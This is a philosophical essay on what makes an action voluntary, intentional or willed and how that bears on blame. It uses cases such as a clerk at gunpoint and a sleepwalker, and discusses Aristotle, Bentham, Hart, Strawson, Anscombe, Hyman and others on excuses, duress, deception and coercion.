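# Voluntary, intentional and free action, and the ability to will, in assigning responsibility

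## What does it mean to call an action voluntary?

In everyday speech, a voluntary action is something a person does by choice. Courts, employers and friends rely on the idea when they decide whether somebody deserves blame, praise, punishment or thanks. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what it involves, partly because the word has several meanings. "Voluntary" can mean that a person did something on purpose, that nothing forced them to do it, or that the act came from a capacity to decide that most adults have and infants lack. An act can be voluntary in one sense and involuntary in another, and the difference often affects how much blame the person deserves.

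In four hypothetical cases, a person hands over somebody else's money. An accomplice takes cash from her employer's safe and gives it to a thief, as the two had agreed. A bank clerk empties the till for a robber who is pointing a gun at him. A clerk at another bank pays a customer's savings to the wrong man because two customers share a surname and he has misread the account number. A sleepwalker takes his flatmate's rent from a drawer and hands it to a passer-by.

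The accomplice acted voluntarily in every sense of the word. The clerk at gunpoint is a harder case. His action seems voluntary because he understood his position and decided to pay, but it seems involuntary because he would never have paid without the gun. The clerk who misread the number paid out willingly, but he would be astonished to hear that he had voluntarily given a customer's savings to a stranger. Hardly anyone would call what the sleepwalker did voluntary, even though nobody threatened or pushed him.

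The answers stop conflicting once we separate three senses of "voluntary". In the first sense, a voluntary act is intentional, meaning that the agent (the person who acts) did it on purpose under a given description. The description matters because a single movement of a clerk's hand can be both "paying a customer" and "paying the wrong man", and the clerk intends only the first. In the second sense, a voluntary act is unconstrained, meaning that no force, threat or lack of an acceptable alternative made the agent do it. In the third sense, a voluntary act is willed, meaning that the agent exercised the ability to will, which is the capacity to decide what to do in the light of reasons and to act on that decision.

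For the description "giving the money to someone who has no right to it", the four cases come out like this:

| Who hands over the money | Intentional? | Unconstrained? | Willed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accomplice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The clerk at gunpoint | Yes | No | Yes |
| The clerk who mistakes the payee | No, although he means to pay out | Yes | Yes |
| The sleepwalker | No | Yes, in that nobody forces or threatens him | No |

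The clerk at gunpoint counts as acting intentionally and from his will because he weighs reasons, and the threat is a strong reason to comply. Zardai (2022), in *Making Sense of the Knobe-effect*, similarly concludes that a man who gives his wallet to an armed robber acts intentionally, since handing it over serves his desire to come through unharmed, but involuntarily, since he would not part with it unless the robber forced him. The sleepwalker gets a "yes" under "unconstrained" because nobody coerces him, but this proves little by itself, since nobody coerces a cat that knocks an envelope of banknotes out of a window either. His "no" under "intentional" is less certain than the other entries, because sleepwalkers find drawers and open doors, and one could argue that some of this has a purpose.

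### Other ways of dividing the word

Writing in the eighteenth century, the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham explains in a footnote to *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that he avoids "voluntary" and "involuntary" because of "the extreme ambiguity of their signification". People sometimes call an act voluntary, he writes, if the will had any part in it, and then the word means "intentional". Sometimes they use it only for acts whose motives are not painful, and then it means "unconstrained" or "uncoerced". And sometimes they mean that the motive, pleasant or painful, occurred to the person without anybody else suggesting it. Bentham calls this last kind of act "spontaneous".

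He adds that "involuntary" can be the opposite of "intentional" or "unconstrained", but never of "spontaneous". Ordinary usage supports this, since we would not say that a woman who goes to the cinema because a friend suggested it went involuntarily.

Two of Bentham's senses are thus close to the intentional and the unconstrained, but spontaneity differs from the ability to will. If the theft was the thief's idea, the accomplice's act was not spontaneous, but she used her ability to will when she considered the proposal and accepted it. A two-year-old who grabs a banknote and gives it to a visitor may act on an impulse that nobody else prompted, though he has little of that ability. Whose idea an act was may affect how much blame each person deserves, as when people judge a ringleader more harshly than a follower, but it does not determine whether the follower is open to blame at all.

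Bentham's test for constraint is also too wide. A man with toothache who goes to the dentist acts from a painful motive, but nobody has coerced him in the ordinary sense. The kind of feeling that moves a person is a poor guide to whether he is coerced, which seems to depend on where the pressure comes from and what alternatives it leaves.

Bentham would keep "involuntary" only for bodily motions in which the will has no share, such as the contraction of the heart and arteries. This is the nearest he comes to an act that is not willed, but he treats it as the far end of a scale of unintentional movement, on which a motion may be unintended in its direction, its speed or the quantity of matter it moves. The scale fits the sleepwalker poorly, because reaching for the drawer is unlike a heartbeat, and we cannot tell from the direction and speed of his hand whether he could grasp a reason to leave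 the money alone.

The chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that the footnote accompanies helps more with the clerk who mistakes the payee. In it, Bentham distinguishes the intention to do an act from the intention to bring about its consequences, and points out that people often have one without the other. You may mean to touch a man without meaning to hurt him, and still hurt him. Similarly, the clerk means to make a payment but doesn't mean to send a customer's savings to a stranger.

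In *Intentional Is Not Voluntary*, Carbonell Palasí (2022) finds that philosophers and ordinary speakers mean at least three things by "voluntary action". The first is activity within the agent's control, which excludes reflexes and sleepwalking. The second is activity the agent does not engage in reluctantly, which excludes students' reading of Hegel against their inclination. The third is activity that nobody has coerced or manipulated the agent into, which excludes handing over a wallet under threat.

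Control, on this list, covers much of what "willed" covers, and the sleepwalker fails both tests. The two differ because a toddler may control his hands well but be unable to weigh reasons for and against what he does with them. Carbonell Palasí's last sense resembles "unconstrained" but is broader, because he argues that deception can also make an intentional act involuntary. He leaves "intentional" off his list because he wants to show that a person can act intentionally but not voluntarily.

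The categories of intentional, unconstrained and willed action leave out reluctance, with good reason, since reluctance by itself excuses very little. An accomplice who reluctantly opens a safe out of loyalty to an old friend has still helped to steal the money. Her reluctance might tell us something about her character, perhaps something to her credit, but she had the same choice as a cheerful accomplice. When people accept "I didn't want to" as an excuse, they usually have in mind the pressure behind the reluctance, and pressure already falls under constraint.

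A more radical proposal is to stop looking for a positive feature that all voluntary acts share. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart holds that the expression "voluntary action" is best understood as ruling out the various excuses. He lists conditions that commonly free a lawbreaker from punishment: being unconscious, being mistaken about what one is doing or its consequences, acting under threats or other gross coercion, and having certain kinds of mental disease. When none of these is present, people say that the offender acted "voluntarily" or "of his own free will".

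Hart's view has the merit of not requiring every voluntary act to contain some special inner ingredient. His list of excuses also fits the four cases well. The clerk who misreads the number is mistaken, the clerk at gunpoint is threatened, and the sleepwalker is unconscious. But if "voluntary" means only that no excuse applies, then saying that the accomplice deserves blame because she acted voluntarily just means that she deserves blame because she has no excuse, which explains nothing. This definition also doesn't explain why a misread number and a mental illness belong on one list. Separate senses of "voluntary" explain this better, since each names something the agent may lack. Hart himself looks elsewhere for what unites the list. He notes that much the same conditions invalidate wills, gifts, contracts and marriages, and he sees a concern with people's choices in both branches of the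 law.

Gilbert Ryle, another Oxford philosopher, thought the word's ordinary use was narrower still. According to *Linguistic Corpora and Ordinary Language*, he held in 1949 that people properly ask whether an act was voluntary only when somebody ought not to have done it, and that philosophers become confused when they extend the question to admirable acts. His view is partly right, because nobody asks whether a clerk voluntarily paid the right customer unless they suspect that something is amiss. But the rule seems too strict, because charities distinguish voluntary donations from compulsory levies, and anyone thanking a donor will care whether the money was given voluntarily.

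### Responsibility, blame and the ways out of it

"Responsible" needs as much care as "voluntary", because it has several senses. The sleepwalker is responsible for the missing rent in the sense that he caused its loss, as a storm may be responsible for a fallen tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this causal responsibility from moral responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. They caused the explosion, but if they had no reason to expect it, their moral responsibility is in doubt. In a third sense, a responsibility is a duty, as in "the bank has a responsibility to its customers".

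In the sense relevant to blame and praise, a person is responsible for an act if they are answerable for it, so that blame or praise can be appropriate. How much they deserve is a separate question. They may deserve neither, since people are answerable for many acts that are neither good nor bad. Being blameworthy or praiseworthy means deserving blame or praise, and both come in degrees. An accomplice who planned a theft for months deserves more blame than one who was persuaded, after long resistance, on the day of the theft, but both are fully answerable for opening the safe. Praise follows somewhat different rules. Small wrongs can earn blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, while minimally decent conduct does not seem enough to earn praise. For example, a clerk is not admired just for paying the right customers, even if he does so for thirty years.

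J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) contrasts two of the ways a person can try to escape blame. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility or none. If a person drops a tea-tray, "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because dropping the tray was a sensible way to head off the quarrel. "There was a wasp" is an excuse.

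Austin uses "responsibility" here for something close to blame. If "responsible" means "answerable", a person with an excuse may well remain responsible, because an excuse removes or reduces blame for a wrong act by someone whom others can otherwise hold to account. A justification makes an act permissible, although acts of its kind are usually wrong. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, observes that both clear a person of blame, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that philosophers and lawyers have found it hard to agree on how they differ. For example, one may say that the clerk at gunpoint did wrong to give away the bank's money but has an excellent excuse. It is at least as natural to say that he did nothing wrong, because his life matters more than the money.

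In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) makes a different distinction, between clearing someone of blame for one act and ceasing to see them as open to blame. He starts from what he calls reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to others' good or ill will towards them. If someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I shall not resent it in the same way. Strawson then sorts the pleas that might soften or remove resentment into two groups.

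One group of pleas includes "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". These pleas concern the injury. Someone who makes one is asking the injured person to see that resentment is out of place this time. Others may still demand reasonable regard from the agent and may resent him on other occasions.

The other group of pleas concerns the agent. Some describe a temporary state, such as "He wasn't himself" or "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion". Most describe lasting conditions, and Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and serious mental illness. These pleas give people reason to suspend the reactive attitudes towards the agent, for a time or altogether, and to take up what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They then see the agent as somebody to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid, whom they can pity or fear but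 cannot really quarrel with.

The two groups are usually called excuses and exemptions. Strawson does not use these words as labels; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gary Watson with introducing the terms in 1987. An exemption is a fact about the agent, such as infancy, that puts him outside the range of praise and blame. Strawson's division does not match Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses. Pleas such as "It was the only way" may justify an act as easily as excuse it, but Strawson groups them with "He didn't know" because none of them challenges the agent's standing as someone who can be praised or blamed. He also admits to dealing in "crude dichotomies". People may feel less resentment towards a man under great strain but still feel some, so exemption, like excuse, can be partial.

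### When one of the senses is missing

The three senses of "voluntary" roughly match these ways out of blame. When the act was not intentional, the likely explanation is accident or negligence. When it was constrained, the agent usually has an excuse, or at least a mitigating circumstance, a fact that lowers blame without removing it. When the agent lacked the ability to will, the usual result is exemption. Much of the later argument about voluntary action tests this matching, and even the examples of the four people with the money do not fit it neatly.

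The clerk's lack of intention rules out theft, but he may still be to blame for mistaking the payee. He deserves no blame if the bank had printed the wrong number on the form, since the loss was then an accident. But if he did not bother to look at the number, he was negligent, meaning that he failed to take care that others could fairly expect of him. Zardai points out that people sometimes deserve blame for what they did neither intentionally nor voluntarily, because it was their own fault that they could not see what they were doing. The law can be harsher. Hart describes offences of "strict liability", such as selling adulterated milk, for which a court may fine a trader who took every proper care and did not know that anything was wrong with the milk. Some jurists reply that such offences are not really criminal, which suggests that they do not regard the fine as a mark of blame.

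The stronger the constraint, the stronger the excuse. A clerk threatened with a gun bears little or no blame. If the robber had only threatened to write a rude letter to the manager, the clerk would still have acted under a threat, but nobody would have accepted it as an excuse for emptying the till. Acts that Aristotle called mixed, such as a captain's decision to throw his cargo overboard in a storm, fall between these extremes. In all these cases, the agent can still be asked to justify what he did. The bank can ask the clerk to explain himself, and he has an answer, whereas it would make little sense to ask the sleepwalker why he thought it right to give away the rent.

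The sleepwalker falls into Strawson's temporary group, which the Open University's teaching material on Strawson describes as people who are generally responsible but whom others do not view as fully responsible at the time of the act. He ordinarily has the ability to will, and he regains it when he wakes. A small child has not yet acquired that ability, and the exemption lasts for years.

Austin's wasp example complicates the match between will and exemption. If a wasp stings a clerk and his arm jerks, scattering a customer's banknotes into the street, the jerk is not an exercise of will, just as the sleepwalker's walking is not. Yet no one would stop regarding the clerk as a responsible person, even for a moment. He has an ordinary excuse, like "He was pushed". So an agent is exempt when he lacks the ability to will, whether for a night or permanently, while a single movement that bypasses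 a working ability counts as an accident.

Even if the sleepwalker is exempt from blame for what he did asleep, he may still be to blame for something he did while awake. If he knew that he walked at night and had promised to keep the rent locked away, his flatmate can fairly blame him for leaving it in an open drawer.

Hart reports that it is fairly simple to prove in court that someone had no control of their muscles, somewhat harder to prove that they did not know a gun was loaded, and much harder to prove that passion or partial mental disease had taken away their self-control. In the harder cases, courts must depend more on what accused people say about themselves. Courts are therefore more cautious about accepting defects of the will than defects of knowledge.

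## Can an action be intentional without being voluntary, or voluntary without being intentional?

A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint does so intentionally, but many people would hesitate to say he does so voluntarily. Some philosophers hold that whatever a person does intentionally they also do voluntarily, however grave the threat. Others think that a threat, or even a lie, can make an act involuntary even though it remains fully intentional. People also seem to do some things voluntarily without intending them.

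### What makes an act intentional

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention. A clerk may intend to balance the till tonight, count the notes with the intention of balancing it, and count them intentionally. The dispute about voluntary action mostly concerns the third form, acting intentionally.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an act is intentional if we can sensibly ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and mean "What is your reason?". If she answers "I didn't know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and the act was not intentional. If she answers "For no particular reason", the act can still be intentional, because she has answered the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket.

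Some answers give a cause but no reason. If a man knocks a cup off a table and says "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump", he has explained the movement, but the face was not his reason for knocking over the cup. Anscombe calls this kind of cause a "mental cause".

The question "Why?" always concerns an act under some description. The clerk who mistakes the payee has a reason for paying a customer but none for paying the wrong man. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally with a single blow. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching text, points out that before we hold someone responsible for an act under a description, we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that the description fit what he was doing.

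Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house's drinking water. Somebody has poisoned the spring to kill the people in the house, and the man knows it. He is moving his arm up and down to pump, pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Each of these is a wider description of the same act, and the last gives the intention with which he does the rest. Suppose the pump also clicks, and somebody asks him why he is beating out that curious rhythm. If he says he hadn't noticed the noise, he is not making it intentionally.

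The American philosopher Donald Davidson is associated with the view that an intentional act is an event caused in the right way by the agent's reasons, typically a desire and a belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Action, Knowledge, and Will* calls this view the "standard story" of action. The man at the pump wants the inhabitants dead and believes that filling the cistern will kill them. This desire and belief together cause his arm to move, so he poisons them intentionally. The clicking is unintentional because no desire to make the noise helps cause it.

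The words "in the right way" are essential to this account. Suppose the man has not yet decided to go through with it, and the thought of killing everyone makes him tremble so violently that he falls on the pump handle and fills the cistern by accident. His desire and belief have caused the result he wanted, but he has not poisoned anyone intentionally. Davidson's followers therefore have to say which causal routes make an action intentional, and this has proved difficult. On Anscombe's approach, the man can reject the question "Why did you fill the cistern?", because he had no reason for falling. But she must still explain what acting for a reason is, if it is more than having a reason that moves one to act.

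The clerk at gunpoint acts intentionally on both theories. If we ask him why he is handing over the money, he can answer "So that he won't shoot me", and his desire to live and his belief that handing it over will save him cause him to open the till. The disagreement is about whether acting intentionally makes his act voluntary.

### The case from threats

Anscombe wrote that "Every intentional action is also voluntary". *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (Narboux, 2020) examines the two pages near the end of her book where she distinguishes the two ideas. Anscombe allows that people may call an intentional act involuntary when they regret having to do it, but thinks that "reluctant" is the more usual word.

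The British philosopher John Hyman rejects her thesis in the article *Voluntariness and Choice* (2013) and the book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015). In the book he proposes, as a rough definition, that a person does something voluntarily if and only if they do not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. A grave enough threat is a form of compulsion, so someone who gives in to one acts knowingly and intentionally, but not voluntarily.

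Hyman's argument starts from a puzzle about duress, the legal defence of having done wrong because another person threatened serious harm. The legal philosopher Dennis Patterson describes the two sides in his 2017 Jotwell review of Hyman's book. In a 1971 English perjury case, Lord Widgery said that duress is a defence when threats have overborne the accused's will, so that the act was no longer voluntary. Other judges and scholars have replied that even a terrible threat leaves people a choice. A witness who fears a beating could still tell the truth and take the beating. They argue that if she has a choice, she acts voluntarily, and it is then hard to see why duress should be a defence.

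Hyman rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that a person who could have refused acted voluntarily. The frightened witness could have told the truth, but it doesn't follow that she lied voluntarily. People in her position often say "I had no choice", meaning that nobody could fairly expect them to take any of the other options. For Hyman, whether they are right depends on how severe the threat was and on what they sacrificed by giving way, so a threat that compels someone to surrender a wallet may not compel him to surrender a child.

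Carbonell Palasí reports an objection by the philosopher Maria Alvarez, who holds that an act is voluntary if it was up to the agent whether to do it and he could have done otherwise. Hyman answers by distinguishing two senses of choice. In the theoretical sense, an alternative is anything a person is able to choose. In the practical sense, it must also meet some standard of acceptability, and Hyman holds that only choice in this sense makes an act voluntary.

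This is a good answer to the puzzle about duress, because it explains how "he could have refused" and "he had no choice" can both be true. It also makes voluntariness depend on whether the alternatives were "acceptable", which is an ethical question rather than a psychological one. Hyman accepts this, and calls voluntariness an ethical concept. As a result, we can no longer work out whether an act was voluntary from the agent's psychology alone and then use the answer to decide how to judge him, because calling the alternatives unacceptable is already part of the judgement.

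The definition also requires that the person acts *out of* compulsion, so someone can be under a real threat and still act voluntarily. Suppose a clerk has planned the robbery with the robber, who waves a gun at him to make it look genuine on camera. The threat is real if changing his mind would put the clerk in danger. But it isn't why he opens the till, so he opens it voluntarily.

### The case from deception

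Hyman's definition mentions ignorance as well as compulsion, but he does not say whether ignorance can make an act involuntary while leaving it intentional. Carbonell Palasí argues that it can, if the ignorance comes from a lie.

He first considers a woman, Elizabeth, who gives money to a charity that secretly spends part of it on exploiting children. She doesn't know about the exploitation, so she finances it neither voluntarily nor intentionally. The difficulty is that if ignorance always rules out both, it can't give us a case of one without the other.

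He first asks how much a person must know or believe to act intentionally. Knowledge seems too much to require. An expert skateboarder may land a spin of two and a half turns in only a third of her attempts. While she is in the air, her chance of failing is too high for her to know that she is completing the spin, but if she lands it, she has done it intentionally. Even true belief seems too much to require. In an example adapted from Davidson, an expert but chronically unconfident typist is making ten carbon copies and wrongly believes that they are not coming out. The typist still makes them intentionally.

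Carbonell Palasí therefore settles on a weaker condition. To do one thing intentionally by doing another, you must believe it possible that you are doing the first by doing the second. The typist can meet this condition, since he may doubt that his typing is producing copies but still think it possible. Elizabeth does not meet it, because she has no idea that giving to the charity could finance exploitation, so she cannot have planned to finance it that way.

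Now suppose that Elizabeth, having learned about the first charity, tells a worker from a second one that she will give nothing unless he assures her that none of the money will go to child exploitation. He falsely assures her of this, and she believes him and donates. She donates intentionally, since she planned to give the money by handing it over and knows that she is doing so. But Carbonell Palasí argues that she does not donate voluntarily, because the worker lied to stop her from seeing that her gift would do what she had said she opposed, and her false belief was decisive in her choice. The lie made her agreement invalid, just as a threat would have.

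Philosophers disagree about whether a lie to a donor matters if she would have donated anyway. Tom Dougherty thinks a lie invalidates consent only if the person would have refused had they known the truth. Victor Tadros holds that it is enough if the lie caused the person to consent. Carbonell Palasí sides with Tadros, since someone who decides on the basis of a lie has not had the chance to weigh the matter properly, even if they would have made the same decision knowing the truth. This view makes a great many acts involuntary. If a shop assistant falsely says that a coat is the last in stock, a customer who buys it for that reason does so involuntarily, even though she wanted a coat and is happy with this one.

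We could also say, more simply, that Elizabeth voluntarily donated to the charity but did not voluntarily finance child exploitation. This extends Anscombe's point about descriptions from intentional acts to voluntary ones, and it does not require any act to be intentional but involuntary. Carbonell Palasí would reply that she agreed to the donation itself under false pretences. He even accepts that, in his sense of the word, she does nothing voluntarily on this occasion, not even stretching out her arm, which seems a lot to accept for the sake of the argument.

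If Elizabeth's donation was involuntary, that may explain why the worker has wronged her and why she can demand her money back. It does not explain why she is free of blame for the exploitation. She is excused because she didn't know about it and had taken care to ask. A threat can both excuse the clerk who pays and make the payment invalid. Deception more clearly invalidates a payment than it excuses the person who makes it, so Carbonell Palasí's case shows more about consent than about blame.

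### Voluntary but not intended

In another version of the case, the man at the pump has no wish to kill anybody. He knows the water is poisoned, but filling the cistern is his job and he wants his wages. Asked why he gave the household poisoned water, he says "I didn't care about that, I wanted my pay". In Anscombe's view, he did not poison the household intentionally. He did not aim at their deaths, and the deaths did not help him earn his pay. They were a foreseen side effect, a result that the agent expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. But he brought the deaths about voluntarily, because he knew what would happen and could have prevented it by stopping.

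This does not clear him of blame. If the people die, Anscombe counts him as a murderer, just as she counts an arsonist who burns down a house without caring who is inside. In other cases the difference between intending and foreseeing does matter to blame. Her example is a man who goes to prison rather than do something disgraceful, knowing that his family will lose his support. Nobody would judge him as if he had set out to leave them destitute. The distinction can therefore affect how much blame somebody deserves, but it does not settle the matter.

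Some philosophers would not distinguish between intending a consequence and merely foreseeing it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined intention so that a person intends every consequence he foresees, and used the definition to argue that the difference between aiming at a consequence and merely foreseeing it has no bearing on responsibility. Anscombe thought this a disastrous mistake. The pump case by itself would not persuade Sidgwick, because he and Anscombe both blame the man. The case of the man who goes to prison is a better test, but Sidgwick could say that the man intends his family's hardship and has a good justification for it. He and Anscombe would then agree about blame while still disagreeing about intention. Ordinary usage may not decide between them either, because Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when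 it is bad.

Idle movements, such as stroking one's beard while reading, are a less important example because hardly anyone is to blame for them. A man who does this may say, when asked why, that he was only fiddling. Anscombe calls such movements voluntary rather than intentional, which is hard to reconcile with her view that "for no particular reason" is a proper answer to "Why?". Narboux describes the disagreement this has caused among her readers, and suggests that she calls them "voluntary" only in a bodily sense that distinguishes them from twitches. Anscombe later denied that idly stroking one's beard is a human action in the full sense.

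The distinction matters more when people fail to act. A neighbour who smells gas and doesn't report it may have decided to say nothing, in which case his omission is intentional. But perhaps he never decided anything and went on watching television. It was still in his power to telephone, and Anscombe follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in holding that this can be enough to make an omission voluntary, without any act of will. Teichmann (2014), in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary*, puts more weight on the reasons a person could give. We ask the neighbour "Why didn't you stop it?" because his answer may show how his will is generally disposed. We would learn something very different about him from "I couldn't be bothered" than from "I was looking after a sick child", even if he was equally able to call in both cases.

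For Anscombe, the most important difference between voluntary and intentional action is that people can do something voluntarily, but not intentionally, without knowing that they are doing it. She imagines a man who drives through a town at ninety miles an hour and says it never occurred to him that anyone might get killed. Even if we believe him, she writes, we may think that it *ought* to have occurred to him. She counts his carelessness as voluntary, although he did not endanger people intentionally. She takes the same view of some people who commit bigamy without having asked whether their partner was already married.

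This creates a problem for anyone who, like Hyman, says that acts done out of ignorance are not voluntary. The driver endangers people partly because he is ignorant of the danger. Hyman does limit what counts as ignorance. In his example, a driver believes he is going the wrong way down a one-way street but doesn't strictly know it, because his source was untrustworthy. That driver has no excuse, since he isn't ignorant in the relevant way. But the first driver never thought of the danger, so he is ignorant in that way.

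One solution, which Anscombe takes from Aquinas, is that ignorance can be voluntary. If the driver could have thought about the danger and had every reason to, his ignorance does not make his action involuntary. This seems right, but it means we cannot tell whether ignorance excuses the driver, or a clerk who pays the wrong man, until we know what he should have found out.

Finally, people undergo some things voluntarily without doing them. A patient under anaesthetic isn't doing anything while the surgeon removes her appendix, but if she agreed to the operation she undergoes it voluntarily. In Anscombe's own example, someone is lying in a punt by the riverbank when a joker pushes it out into the river, and she is delighted. She did not choose to be on the water, but Anscombe says that her being there can count as voluntary, because she consents and makes no protest.

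The surgery is the clearer case because the patient consented beforehand and the surgeon would not have operated otherwise. The woman in the punt had no say in whether she left the bank. We would naturally say that she didn't *mind*, which is weaker than saying that she went voluntarily. If the punt hits a swimmer in its first second on the water, her delight hardly makes her responsible for the injury. If she could easily have steered away but didn't, she is responsible for failing to steer.

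### Is the disagreement only about words?

Anscombe and Hyman may simply be using "voluntary" in two senses. The clerk at gunpoint acts voluntarily if the word means "intentional", but not if it means "unconstrained". Anscombe draws a similar distinction in lectures from 1989 that Narboux quotes. She says that a man who acts because someone has threatened him with pain or eviction would not claim to have acted "quite voluntarily". But in a broader sense, an act is voluntary if it was in the agent's power to do it or not, and in that sense the man's act was voluntary, since he could have resisted.

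This settles whether intentional acts are always voluntary. They are in Anscombe's broader sense of "voluntary", but not always in Hyman's, and neither has refuted the other. It also reduces the legal puzzle to a choice between two ways of speaking. A judge can say that the threatened witness did not lie voluntarily, or that she lied voluntarily but has an excuse, and acquit her either way.

Ryle restricted the word "voluntary" to faults. Anscombe rejected this restriction, and Hyman's account suggests a more moderate correction. Hyman agrees with Ryle that the word has to do with ethics, but points out that ignorance and compulsion can also affect acts that are not faults. His examples include paying a fine and joining the army as a conscript. Neither is wrong, yet it makes sense to say that a conscript didn't join voluntarily and that a volunteer did.

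The verbal reply leaves open which of these senses responsibility depends on. Responsibility can't always depend on intention, because the man who pumps poisoned water for his wages is responsible for the deaths even though he didn't intend them. Nor can it depend on freedom from constraint, if being responsible means being answerable, because the clerk at gunpoint is still answerable for paying. If he had handed over a colleague to be shot just to save himself a bruise, we would certainly want to hear his explanation. Responsibility in these cases seems to depend on something closer to Anscombe's broader sense, that it was in the person's power to act or not. Even this power is not enough without the ability to will, since a toddler may have the power to let go of a banknote.

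Constraint matters more when we ask who should bear the costs. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti (2008) argues that we may not hold people responsible for a choice, in the sense of making them bear some of its costs, if they made it because they had no acceptable alternative. On this view, a bank may ask the clerk to explain the empty till but may not take the missing money out of his wages. Queloz (2022), in an article on the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues against the pressure to deepen the idea of the voluntary, and there is a case for similar caution here. If we can use one sense of "voluntary" to decide whether the clerk must answer for what he did, and another to decide what he can fairly be made to pay, we may not need a third sense that covers both.

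## When do threats, offers and hardship make an action unfree?

A bank clerk gives way to a robber's threat, but people also give way to storms, hunger and debt, and some say they could not refuse an offer because the money was too good. Not all of these pressures take away a person's freedom. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when someone acts under constraint, but they disagree about a case as common as a poor man taking a dangerous job.

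### Force and hard choices

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a person acts under force when the cause lies outside him and he contributes nothing to it. His examples are a man carried off by a whirlwind and a man carried off by people he cannot resist. Similarly, if two thieves carry a clerk out of a bank, he has not chosen to leave, even reluctantly. Kiener's *Coercion* calls this "physical coercion" when people exert the force, and contrasts it with "volitional coercion", usually by threats, in which the victim has to do something himself.

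Hall, in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that even a person moved by force contributes something. The clerk can cling to the thieves, struggle or go limp, and each changes how they carry him. That is true, but if the thieves are strong enough, struggling affects only how he leaves the bank. Clinging is a better objection, because a man who helps his captors is responsible for that help, and force excuses him only for the part of the event he could not control.

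A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm chooses to do it. Aristotle remarks that no one throws away property for nothing, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. He compares the captain with a man whom a tyrant orders to do something disgraceful. The tyrant holds the man's parents or children and will kill them unless he obeys.

Aristotle calls acts like a captain throwing cargo overboard in a storm "mixed", but thinks they are closer to voluntary acts than to involuntary ones. We have to judge an act by the agent's aim at the time he does it, and in the storm the captain wants the cargo gone. The movement of his limbs also starts in him, so it is up to him whether to throw the cargo or keep it. We can call the act involuntary only "in itself", meaning apart from the storm, since nobody would choose to throw away cargo for its own sake. But people always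 act in particular circumstances, and in these circumstances the captain chose to throw it.

Hall points out that this last qualification does not apply only to acts done under pressure, because in Aristotle's own view we choose everything as a means to something else. A man who swallows bitter medicine or gets up at five to go to work would not choose to do either for its own sake. If the captain is under constraint and the early riser is not, the difference must have to do with how bad their alternatives are.

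Aristotle says that we sometimes praise people for enduring something disgraceful or painful for the sake of a great and noble result, and blame them for enduring great disgrace for a trifle. We pardon people without praising them when they do wrong under pressure that is "too strong for human nature" and that no one could bear. For some acts, though, Aristotle does not accept compulsion as an excuse at all, and he says a person should suffer the most painful death rather than commit them. His example is Alcmaeon, a character in Euripides who says he was compelled to kill his mother, an excuse Aristotle finds absurd. According to an editor's note in a teaching translation of *Book 3*, Alcmaeon's father had threatened to curse him unless he killed her.

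He offers no rule for when a person should endure an evil rather than do the deed that would avoid it, because cases differ too much. He adds that sticking to the decision is even harder than making it.

### Fear, a locked room and two cities

Later writers concluded more firmly from such cases that people who act from fear act voluntarily. Thomas Aquinas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, thought that violence against a person's body could make what happened involuntary, but that giving way from fear of violence did not. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes agreed about fear. In *Leviathan* (1651), he says that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly and could have refused, so he acts freely. Hobbes also held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when the person agrees in order to save his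 life and no sovereign forbids it. On this view, someone who promises a ransom to bandits owes them the money once they have let him go, unless the law says otherwise.

Hobbes is right that fear usually leaves people able to refuse. But if freedom is only the ability to refuse, the robber takes none of the clerk's freedom. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) suggests that Hobbes leaves out the victim's wish not to face the choice. Once the highwayman has said "Your money or your life", his victim wants to hand over the money, and he gets what he most wants in the circumstances. But he never wanted to have to choose between his money and his life, and the highwayman has frustrated that wish.

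An action can also be voluntary without being free. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagines a man who is fast asleep when others carry him into a room with somebody he has longed to see and lock the door. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, although he is not at liberty to leave. So having no alternative does not by itself make an action involuntary.

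The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti makes a similar point with two examples, which appear in Ben Colburn's article on her work, *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008). Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by an impenetrable wire fence. Daisy lives in an unfenced city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave and stays only because she would die on the way. In Olsaretti's terms, Daisy is free to leave because nobody prevents her from going, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy is unfree to leave but stays voluntarily, because the fence is not why she stays.

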